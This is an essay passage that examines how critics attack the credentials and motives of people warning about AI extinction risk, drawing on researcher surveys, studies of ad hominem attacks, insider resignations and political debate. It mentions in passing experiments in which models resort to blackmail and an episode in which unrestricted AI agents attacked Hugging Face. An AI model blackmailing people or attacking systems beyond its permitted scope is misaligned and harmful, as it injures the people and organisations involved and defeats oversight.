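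With so many people not answering, it matters whether worried researchers were keener to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to answer. If *p* is the true share of researchers who see at least a 10 per cent risk, their share of the respondents would be

3*p* ÷ (3*p* + 1 − *p*)

This would reduce the reported figure from 40 per cent to about 18 per cent in the 2023 survey, and from 50 per cent to 25 per cent in the 2024 survey. The threefold figure is only Christiano's supposition, but even if it is correct, a quarter of researchers would still see a substantial risk on the 2024 figures.

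Grace has evidence that the true bias is smaller. In 2023, about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the median. But these respondents had thought least about the question, and Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to safety research.

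The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which everybody survives, and Grace admits that she doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. In another study, people gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million after researchers showed them examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated that result. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about the 2023 survey, objects to the framing of the extinction question and draws attention to effective altruism, whose preoccupation with future dangers, critics say, distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

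A survey from University College London seems to contradict Grace's. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. Karanam fairly concludes that researchers aren't preoccupied with the apocalypse, but the title suggests that they aren't concerned about it, which is the same mistake Etzioni made. A person can see a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came up in only 11 per cent of responses.

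| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited researchers | 29 | 29% | How good or bad will human-level AI be? | Over half gave at least 15% to bad or extremely bad |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | When will superintelligence arrive? | 92.5% chose more than 25 years or never |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
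| University College London | Over 4,000 | 4% | What worries you most about AI? | About 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Probably under 10% | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Over half gave at least 10% |

Most of the worried researchers do not share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

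### Citing laureates when credentials don't matter

Defenders of Yudkowsky tell readers to ignore his lack of a degree because only the argument counts, then add that Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, is worried too. Critics can fairly ask whether these claims are consistent. Hinton's prize supports the warning only if credentials matter, and if they do, it is hard to see why Yudkowsky's lack of them shouldn't count against him.

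Whether this is inconsistent depends on what the advocate cites Hinton to show. If a critic says that no expert believes AI could cause extinction, Hinton is a counterexample, and an advocate can point this out even if they think prizes are worthless as evidence about AI. They can also say to someone who believes only people with prizes, "Then by your own rule you should listen to Hinton." Locke called this kind of argument ad hominem, and making it doesn't commit the advocate to the rule.

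An advocate who says that extinction is a serious risk *because* Hinton thinks so is relying on testimony, so Hinton's credentials matter a good deal. This fits with Yudkowsky's account of screening off, since he allows that authority is evidence for people who can't fully check an argument. But the advocate then has to accept that LeCun's opinion is also evidence, and that Yudkowsky's unsupported word on a technical point is worth less than Hinton's. Advocates contradict themselves only if they call credentials irrelevant whenever credentials don't support their case.

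Some advocates go well beyond rebuttal and claim expert consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by researchers at MIRI, refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Their evidence is that hundreds of "luminaries" signed the 2023 statement, that Bengio, "the most cited living scientist", put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and that 38 per cent of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the other 62 per cent gave a lower probability or none. A differently worded question in the same survey produced 51 per cent, which still shows a divided field. The researchers also use Bengio's reputation to support a global halt, which would need much more argument than his estimate provides.

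The Center for AI Safety overstated its own document in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described top scientists as warning that the risk is "on scale with nuclear war". The sentence they had signed was about priorities, and a person can give two dangers similar priority without thinking them equally likely or equally bad.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a more careful case. It collects estimates of the probability of doom, ranging from under 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and concludes that the danger deserves serious attention instead of dismissal as science fiction. This is close to a rebuttal, and the estimates support it. But the list of "expert estimates" includes Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, neither of whom is an AI researcher. It also quotes the mean of 14.4 per cent from the 2023 survey,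 though the median of 5 per cent is a better guide to what a typical researcher thought, because a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably.

### Three laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Advocates cite Hinton and Bengio, and sceptics cite LeCun, so neither side can use the award to settle the disagreement.

The two-to-one split among the three laureates gives advocates limited support, because the men have been colleagues on and off for decades, so their opinions aren't independent, and one change of mind would reverse the majority. The two who are worried also don't say that disaster will happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists their estimates as 10–20 per cent for Hinton and 20 per cent for Bengio, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun. Taking 15 per cent for Hinton and 0.01 for LeCun, the average is about 12 per cent. Some forecasters prefer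 to multiply the three odds and take the cube root, which gives more influence to extreme answers and produces about 1.6 per cent. The results differ by a factor of seven, and the scientists' prizes give the reader no basis for choosing between the methods.

None of these figures is close to Yudkowsky's, which the same list puts above 95 per cent. Citing Hinton and Bengio is a reasonable way to show that Yudkowsky's subject is respectable, but using their names to support his near-certainty misrepresents their views.

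Expert opinion is still useful when equally qualified experts disagree. If the best-qualified people had all put the risk below one in a million, a lay reader would have had a strong reason to ignore it. Because they haven't, the reader shouldn't dismiss the risk easily, but has to examine the laureates' reasons to judge it any further.

### The warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said the US government should support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that progress. They didn't mention extinction.

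Jacob Coxon shared the warning when he left Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that had over 24 million views by the time it appeared in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Others soon joined him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, though he considered current models low-risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10 per cent, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction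 warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

These people have the hands-on experience that Brooks found lacking in Musk and Hawking, and they are evidently still worried. However, companies that talk about superintelligence may attract staff who already believe in it, so the number of worried employees is weaker evidence than it looks. Insiders also disagreed with one another. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) relays a BBC story in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the warnings vague.

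### From competence to motive

Coxon had trained models himself, so several critics asked who stood to gain from the warnings instead of questioning his expertise. Two days after his post, the conservative blogger Stauffer noted in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (2026) that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. From the left, Lennard complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that talk of apocalypse drew attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives got rich. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents such warnings as a way for insiders to declare their own work supremely important and worth enormous investment. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

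The emphasis of the public argument does seem to have shifted, but this doesn't show that individual critics changed their story. Brooks, Horgan and Watkins had made the earlier complaints, and other people made these. Nor did everyone switch to motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, simply called the worries "made up", according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. (Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.)

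Critics also questioned the motives of people warning about AI before 2026. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would let them capture the industry. Hassabis's credentials were hard to dispute, and when the people giving a warning are well qualified, motive is one of the few personal objections left.

The accusation of self-interest fits some speakers much better than others. An executive who stays at an AI company may profit if investors conclude that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Coxon had resigned, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, so marketing seems an unlikely motive. The claim that signatories want regulation to protect their employers is harder to judge. Any rule to slow the most advanced AI would restrain those employers first, but it might also stop rivals from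 catching up, so both a sincere person and a cynic could ask for it. The accusation of self-interest may damage trust whether or not it is fair. At most, it is a reason to discount what the executives say, and readers would still have the academics' opinions.

Alexander relies on those academics to answer the charge, arguing that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as company staff. The surveys largely support him. In 2023 Grace found a median risk of at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia, and Karanam's 3 per cent also held in both. If the companies had made up the fear to sell products, you would expect their staff to give higher estimates than academics. Alexander also traces Amodei's concern to a recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei publicly worried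 about an arms race between AI developers.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger. But Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about motive "clearly false", because the mildest of them doesn't require any invention. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as advertising. A company can sincerely believe its product is dangerous and also find that saying so impresses customers. Alexander makes a small charge of motive himself when, after describing how Hinton and Bengio turned to activism, he remarks in parentheses that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company" and isn't worried.

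Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the insiders are sincere but wrong. He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that one may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He says companies get around this by supposing that their models will program better versions of themselves, an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He thinks the real danger is recklessness. His example is a set of experiments in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them behind poor barriers, which led to attacks on the AI company Hugging Face. After talking to people connected with the companies, he came to believe that futurist ideas explain this behaviour better than commercial pressure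 does.

His main objection is about the technology, so it doesn't depend on whether insiders are honest or well qualified. But he mostly asserts the crucial step, that larger language models won't lead to superintelligence, and a sixty-year-old idea can still turn out to be right. One reader replied that the best models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. That makes it harder to be confident about what present methods can't do, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, since a model can master a test without matching people at everything else.

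Newport ends by calling the companies' staff "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Weirdness may be a reason to supervise them closely, but it is irrelevant to whether their models can improve themselves. Researchers can study that directly by measuring how much of the work each model does in building the next one, and whether progress speeds up as that share grows.

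## Effects on the credibility of the field

Spillover happens when people's judgements of a field's best-known speakers change how credible they find the whole field. For example, a reader who distrusts Yudkowsky may also distrust researchers who have never met him. Spillover can also help a field, as Hinton's Nobel Prize could if it made people take an unknown graduate student more seriously.

To show that distrust of a spokesperson spills over to the field, researchers would have to give people the same message from different speakers. They could take a page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tell a third of their readers that Yudkowsky wrote it, tell another third that Hinton did, and give the rest no name. They would then ask everyone how far they trusted AI safety research in general, and perhaps whether governments should fund it. If the groups' answers differed by more than chance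 could explain, the name on the page must have caused the difference. Asking only about the page wouldn't be enough, because a reader can doubt something Yudkowsky wrote without thinking any worse of other researchers. The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation.

Nobody seems to have studied whether challenging the credentials of AI risk spokespeople from outside academia affects the credibility of the field. The closest studies are about attacks on scientists in general, the reading preferences of machine learning researchers, and one audience at Harvard.

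### Attacks on a scientist's degree

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues tested how much people's support for a scientific claim falls when they read something bad about the scientist. They gave 439 college students a questionnaire with 24 statements, half of which were there to hide the study's purpose. The other 12 were scientific claims, mostly medical, which the researchers had either invented or expected to be unfamiliar. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

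Each student saw six of the claims alone and six with a sentence of criticism, each of a different kind. A student might read that Martinez's study had no control group, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that his advanced degree came from a university "with a reputation for having very low standards". Students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Other students saw the same claims without the criticism, so Barnes and colleagues could measure how far each kind of criticism moved opinion. They repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

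| Criticism | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

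The last two criticisms, which concern competence, had no statistically significant effect in either experiment. For education, the two results pooled give a likely effect between a fall of 0.17 points and a rise of 0.03. So the true effect may be zero, and is almost certainly much smaller than the effect of a conflict of interest.

A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a missing control group, if not more, although Barnes and colleagues had expected flaws in the data to do more damage than any purely personal attack. Drawing on a theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, they suggest that attacks on a scientist's ability may matter less to laypeople than attacks on the other two.

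If people react to warnings about AI in the same way, remarks about Yudkowsky's schooling do very little harm to his argument, while accusations of self-interest do a lot. Critics who called the warnings a sales pitch in September 2026 would then have made the more damaging charge, whether or not it was fair.

But every scientist in the study had the title "Dr.", and the attack on education described a poor degree, not a missing one. Readers may require a doctorate but care little about its quality. In that case they could overlook Martinez's poor degree and still dismiss someone who left school after eighth grade. It is harder to explain in this way why the accusation of sloppiness had so little effect, because it concerned the scientist's work. People may also judge claims about foot powder less strictly than claims about a global catastrophe. The students rated only the claims, so the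 study can't show whether they thought any worse of Martinez's colleagues.

### What machine learning researchers liked to read

Researchers may care more about competence than the public does. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study that found sound methods mattered much more than funding to a researcher's credibility. They suggest its results may have differed from theirs because its participants were scientists.

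Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences to go through eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the introductions by all three ratings combined.

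| Overall rank | Author | Author's background | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Professor working on language models | 1st, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | Computer science professor | 1st, with Bowman |
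| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | 3rd |

Gates and Burns conclude that the researchers preferred material that was technical, not too philosophical, and written for them, usually by other machine learning researchers. In written comments, several said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They also disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

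The ratings may be evidence that the speaker matters, but they can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text, because each author had written something different. One commenter on the study noted that the two lowest-rated pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were perhaps also the most direct about existential risk. Carlsmith's talk might have done just as badly if a machine learning professor had written it. Christiano came sixth despite his excellent technical credentials.

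Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came second with a talk about interviews with roughly 100 AI researchers. The talk may have done well because it let participants hear from their peers, regardless of who presented it. Participants may also have been polite, since they knew who had written each piece and Gates was running the study.

All participants saw the material in the same order, so a bad impression of Carlsmith, who came third, could have affected their view of the later pieces. The sample was also too small to support the finer distinctions. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, and another commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29 per cent of the time.

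Another commenter asked why Gates and Burns seemed to assume that the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work. If the researchers disliked Carlsmith's argument because they had found a fault in it, a better-qualified speaker would not have helped. Gates and Burns also included nothing by Yudkowsky or Soares, so their study doesn't show that either man puts researchers off.

### An evening at Harvard

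A third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports what the audience thought before and after a public talk that Soares himself gave about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

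About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 who described their familiarity as "expert level", 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, two people would both lower it a quarter of the time, so the result among self-described experts could easily be due to chance. Nine people would all raise it only once in 512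 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the result among newcomers.

The survey identified "experts" by asking how much people had heard or read about arguments that AI could threaten humanity, so the group could include devoted LessWrong readers with no expertise in AI as well as engineers. People who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, so the result doesn't show that competent listeners found flaws in Soares's argument, although they may have.

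The newcomers' reaction counts against the strongest version of the spillover worry. Soares has neither a doctorate nor hands-on experience of machine learning, yet most of the few listeners who knew little about the subject became more worried after an hour with him. But the study had no second speaker for comparison, so we can't tell whether Hinton would have persuaded more or fewer of them with the same talk. The setting may also have made up for Soares's lack of credentials, since Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event and a member of the university's physics department sat beside him.

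Self-selection is an even bigger problem. People put off by Soares's background probably did not attend. Before he spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people took only the first survey. If all of them had lowered their estimates before leaving, 46 people in total would have lowered their estimates and only 29 would have raised them. That is very unlikely, but even a few such people would weaken the result.

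Soares was also reporting on his own talk. Kestin and Soares list most of these weaknesses and mention that people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to say it worked.

### Researchers who kept their distance

There are some signs of harm in the history of AI safety. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two colleagues. The paper introduced many machine learning researchers to the subject. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, and the six wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing up superintelligence. They may have wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's reputation, but the reason they gave was that extreme scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Researchers who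 wanted to run experiments that year also had good reason to prefer an example like the vase.

Open Philanthropy worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, so it too was considering how the association would look to others. But its advisers had found MIRI's research unimpressive, and a funder would also hesitate to endorse unimpressive research by people with doctorates.

It is harder to say why so many prominent researchers said nothing about extinction before 2023. Some were probably afraid of ridicule, perhaps for associating with the people already giving the warning, or perhaps for raising a subject most people knew from *The Terminator*. Hinton gave a different reason when he left Google, saying he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The best-known people giving the warning in 2023 were largely the same as in 2013, but the technology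 had changed enormously. If their reputation had been his main reason for staying away, advances in the technology wouldn't have changed his mind.

Some people in the industry say the speakers are a problem. In September 2026, someone asked why AI executives and engineers rarely engage in public with people like Yudkowsky and Soares. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the two "don't know how hard they've made it to take them seriously", partly because of their "high horse". He added that he takes Yudkowsky quite seriously but has to suppress an "immune reaction" to do so. His reply is about the closest thing to a first-hand description of the problem, and it has nothing to do with degrees. It also concerns only these two men, not everyone who works on AI safety.

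Gyges (2026) extends a judgement of Yudkowsky to the whole field in a hostile essay subtitled *These people shouldn't make policy*. Gyges calls Yudkowsky "a fan fiction author" and describes everyone outside his circle who works on AI safety as, in effect, a smokescreen for that circle. Duncan titles early chapters of his own essay "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", then follows the community into the laboratories, the safety institutes and the government.

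Both writers plainly want readers to judge a field by its founders, which is usually a bad way to judge one. Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes, and this has not hurt astronomy's credibility. Judging a field by its founder makes more sense when later researchers still rely on something the founder asserted but never tested, because they would then share any mistake. A critic could look for such mistakes in papers that borrow Yudkowsky's assumptions about how minds pursue goals. But the result of an experiment that measures how often a model resorts to blackmail does not depend on anything Yudkowsky asserted.

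It is also unclear how much the founders' background influenced these writers' opinions. Someone who opposes AI regulation for other reasons and then finds an embarrassing story about its supporters will probably write much the same essay as someone whose opposition began with the story.

### Growth despite the critics

The field has attracted a good deal of money and jobs, which suggests that its spokespeople have not ruined its reputation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. People who came up through the programmes they funded found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

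Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States followed. In 2025 both governments replaced the word "safety" in the names, Britain with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation". The renaming is weak evidence that credential challenges hurt the field's credibility, because new governments with their own priorities had taken office in both countries by then, and neither attributed the change to anyone's lack of a degree.

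The field's growth doesn't show that its spokespeople did no harm, because it might have grown faster with others. Spokespeople can also contribute things other than credibility, such as a larger audience. Suppose a cautious professor's book persuades 20 of its 100 readers, while Yudkowsky's persuades 50 of 1,000. Yudkowsky has won more supporters, but he has also left 950 readers unpersuaded, and some of them may now be less willing to listen to anyone else on the subject. The field might have been better off with the professor if those readers include people who decide what a leading conference publishes, but it has lost very little if they would never otherwise have heard of AI safety.

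The numbers in this paragraph are invented, but campaigners have found that the choice of speaker can greatly affect audience size. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. One video that it paid another YouTube creator to make with it got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. SciShow's presenter, Hank Green, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", so a speaker can bring a large audience to a warning without believing it.

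Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a nonprofit, practised talking about AI risk with strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He first told them he was an AI researcher, then that he thought everyone might die, and he found that they usually wanted to hear more. The job title may have helped, but he doesn't seem to have tried leaving it out.

### The speaker or the message

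People may also ignore a warning of extinction because they don't want to hear about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

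Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-last in most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people resist warnings of AI catastrophe. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid takeover by AI feels unrealistic. And they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, as a parent can with a story about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. None of these reasons depends on who is speaking, so on this account a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would get attention and then meet resistance even if Hinton had written the book.

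They also note that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, although its signatories were about as well credentialed as any group could be. If the public had stayed away because Yudkowsky lacked credentials, you might expect the statement to have attracted more interest.

The test has weaknesses. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who focus on AI safety and would like campaigners to talk about jobs and children. Because respondents had to choose between messages, some theme had to come last, even if they found all six convincing. People may also believe a message even if a different one would get them to sign a petition. In various polls, about 60 per cent of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

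The result could even be due to spillover. By October 2025 Americans had been hearing about extinction for years, often from the same few people, and some may have turned against the theme because of them. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the messages but not the speakers, so they can't rule this out. But it seems unlikely to explain much, because most of their respondents had probably never heard of Yudkowsky or Soares.

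Small changes to a message can also have large effects when the speaker stays the same. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety on his YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one of them, about an Anthropic experiment, did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views, according to the newspaper.

### Senator Sanders and his experts

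On 4 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video about whether AI would become smarter than humans and endanger them. He wrote that he had gone to Silicon Valley to ask "some of the leading AI experts", and the post showed Yudkowsky speaking. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* describes the interviewees as officials from MIRI and a former employee of OpenAI. Ladish was also in the video, and both men appeared in *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April.

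Sanders acknowledged that he was relying on testimony. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that at a press conference later that month, he said his view of AI was shared by "people who know a lot more about this issue than I do". Critics could therefore fairly ask how much those people know, and his label for them made the question harder to answer. Calling Yudkowsky one of the first people to study the danger would have been accurate, and it would have given Gyges, who puts the post near the top of the October essay, less to criticize.

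Sanders next turned to professors, who had more conventional qualifications than the man without a degree, but critics objected to their nationality or their opinions. On 29 April he held a 75-minute discussion at the Capitol with scientists from the United States and, by video, from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). One of them was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype, Bender and Hanna (2026) called Tegmark and the others "x-riskers" and described the event as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism".

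Common Dreams announced a third group in September, when Sanders planned a briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra. Hinton's prizes haven't ended the dispute about expertise either. That same month, the podcast host Ezra Klein asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) argues that Huang should have answered that Hinton's claims go far beyond the subject he knows. Its example is Hinton's advice in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. The essay argues that he was wrong because he hadn't asked what radiologists do besides reading scans. This is a good example of trespassing on another field, and it should make people careful about Hinton's forecasts for other professions. It is a weaker reason to doubt what he says about neural networks, which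 he has studied for most of his life.

Working at an AI company did not prevent challenges to a spokesperson's expertise either. After Coxon's warning, somebody called him an entry-level employee. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon was wrong to fear extinction by 2030 but called this description absurd, given Coxon's time at OpenAI.

Critics objected to each of these speakers, and better credentials changed the objection without removing it, so a field that replaced all its outsiders with professors could still expect plenty of attacks on its speakers. Credentials can still help, since some listeners who would ignore Yudkowsky may well have listened to Hinton. This effect is hard to see because people who are quietly persuaded rarely write about it.

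Much of the political abuse ignores qualifications. Political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call people in AI safety "doomers", a label that can apply to a laureate as easily as to a blogger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the doomers' incendiary rhetoric. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That may have harmed everyone who warns about AI, but because of the book's content rather than its authors' education.

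### Support from people with other worries

The warning still gained political support. On 3 September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* described concern about AI as gaining momentum in both parties. By then Yudkowsky was probably better known than ever.

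His supporters can't take this as proof that he helped, because Americans were turning against the AI industry for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that three polling organisations found opinion on data centres changing in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. The change began before or around the time of the Sanders video. In a later survey, 77 per cent of respondents worried that electricity prices would rise, a concern that doesn't depend on any theory of superintelligence.

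Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional AI safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more members and stronger lobbies. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, Sanders talked about extinction at length and she didn't. One of his advisers accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development", a complaint about loyalty that academic credentials wouldn't answer. A reader of the article made a similar point in Sanders's favour, writing that people believe him about existential risk because they know he isn't trying to promote big technology companies. If the reader is right, the public is treating Sanders, who has no credentials in AI, much as Barnes and colleagues' subjects treated Dr. Martinez, caring more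 about whose side he is on than about what he studied.

The extent of spillover also depends on where people draw the boundaries of the field. In the subtitle of his November essay, Pinker promises to discuss "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Someone who accepts this difference can call Yudkowsky's scenarios preposterous and still respect the engineers who test models for dangerous behaviour. Gyges does not accept it, at least for now, and on that view every embarrassment at the centre of the field also embarrasses the engineers.

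People who work on other problems with AI may also suffer. Merve Hickok runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against, just when the technology's effects on civil rights need more of their attention. She blames the money that has poured into both camps and doesn't mention anyone's education.
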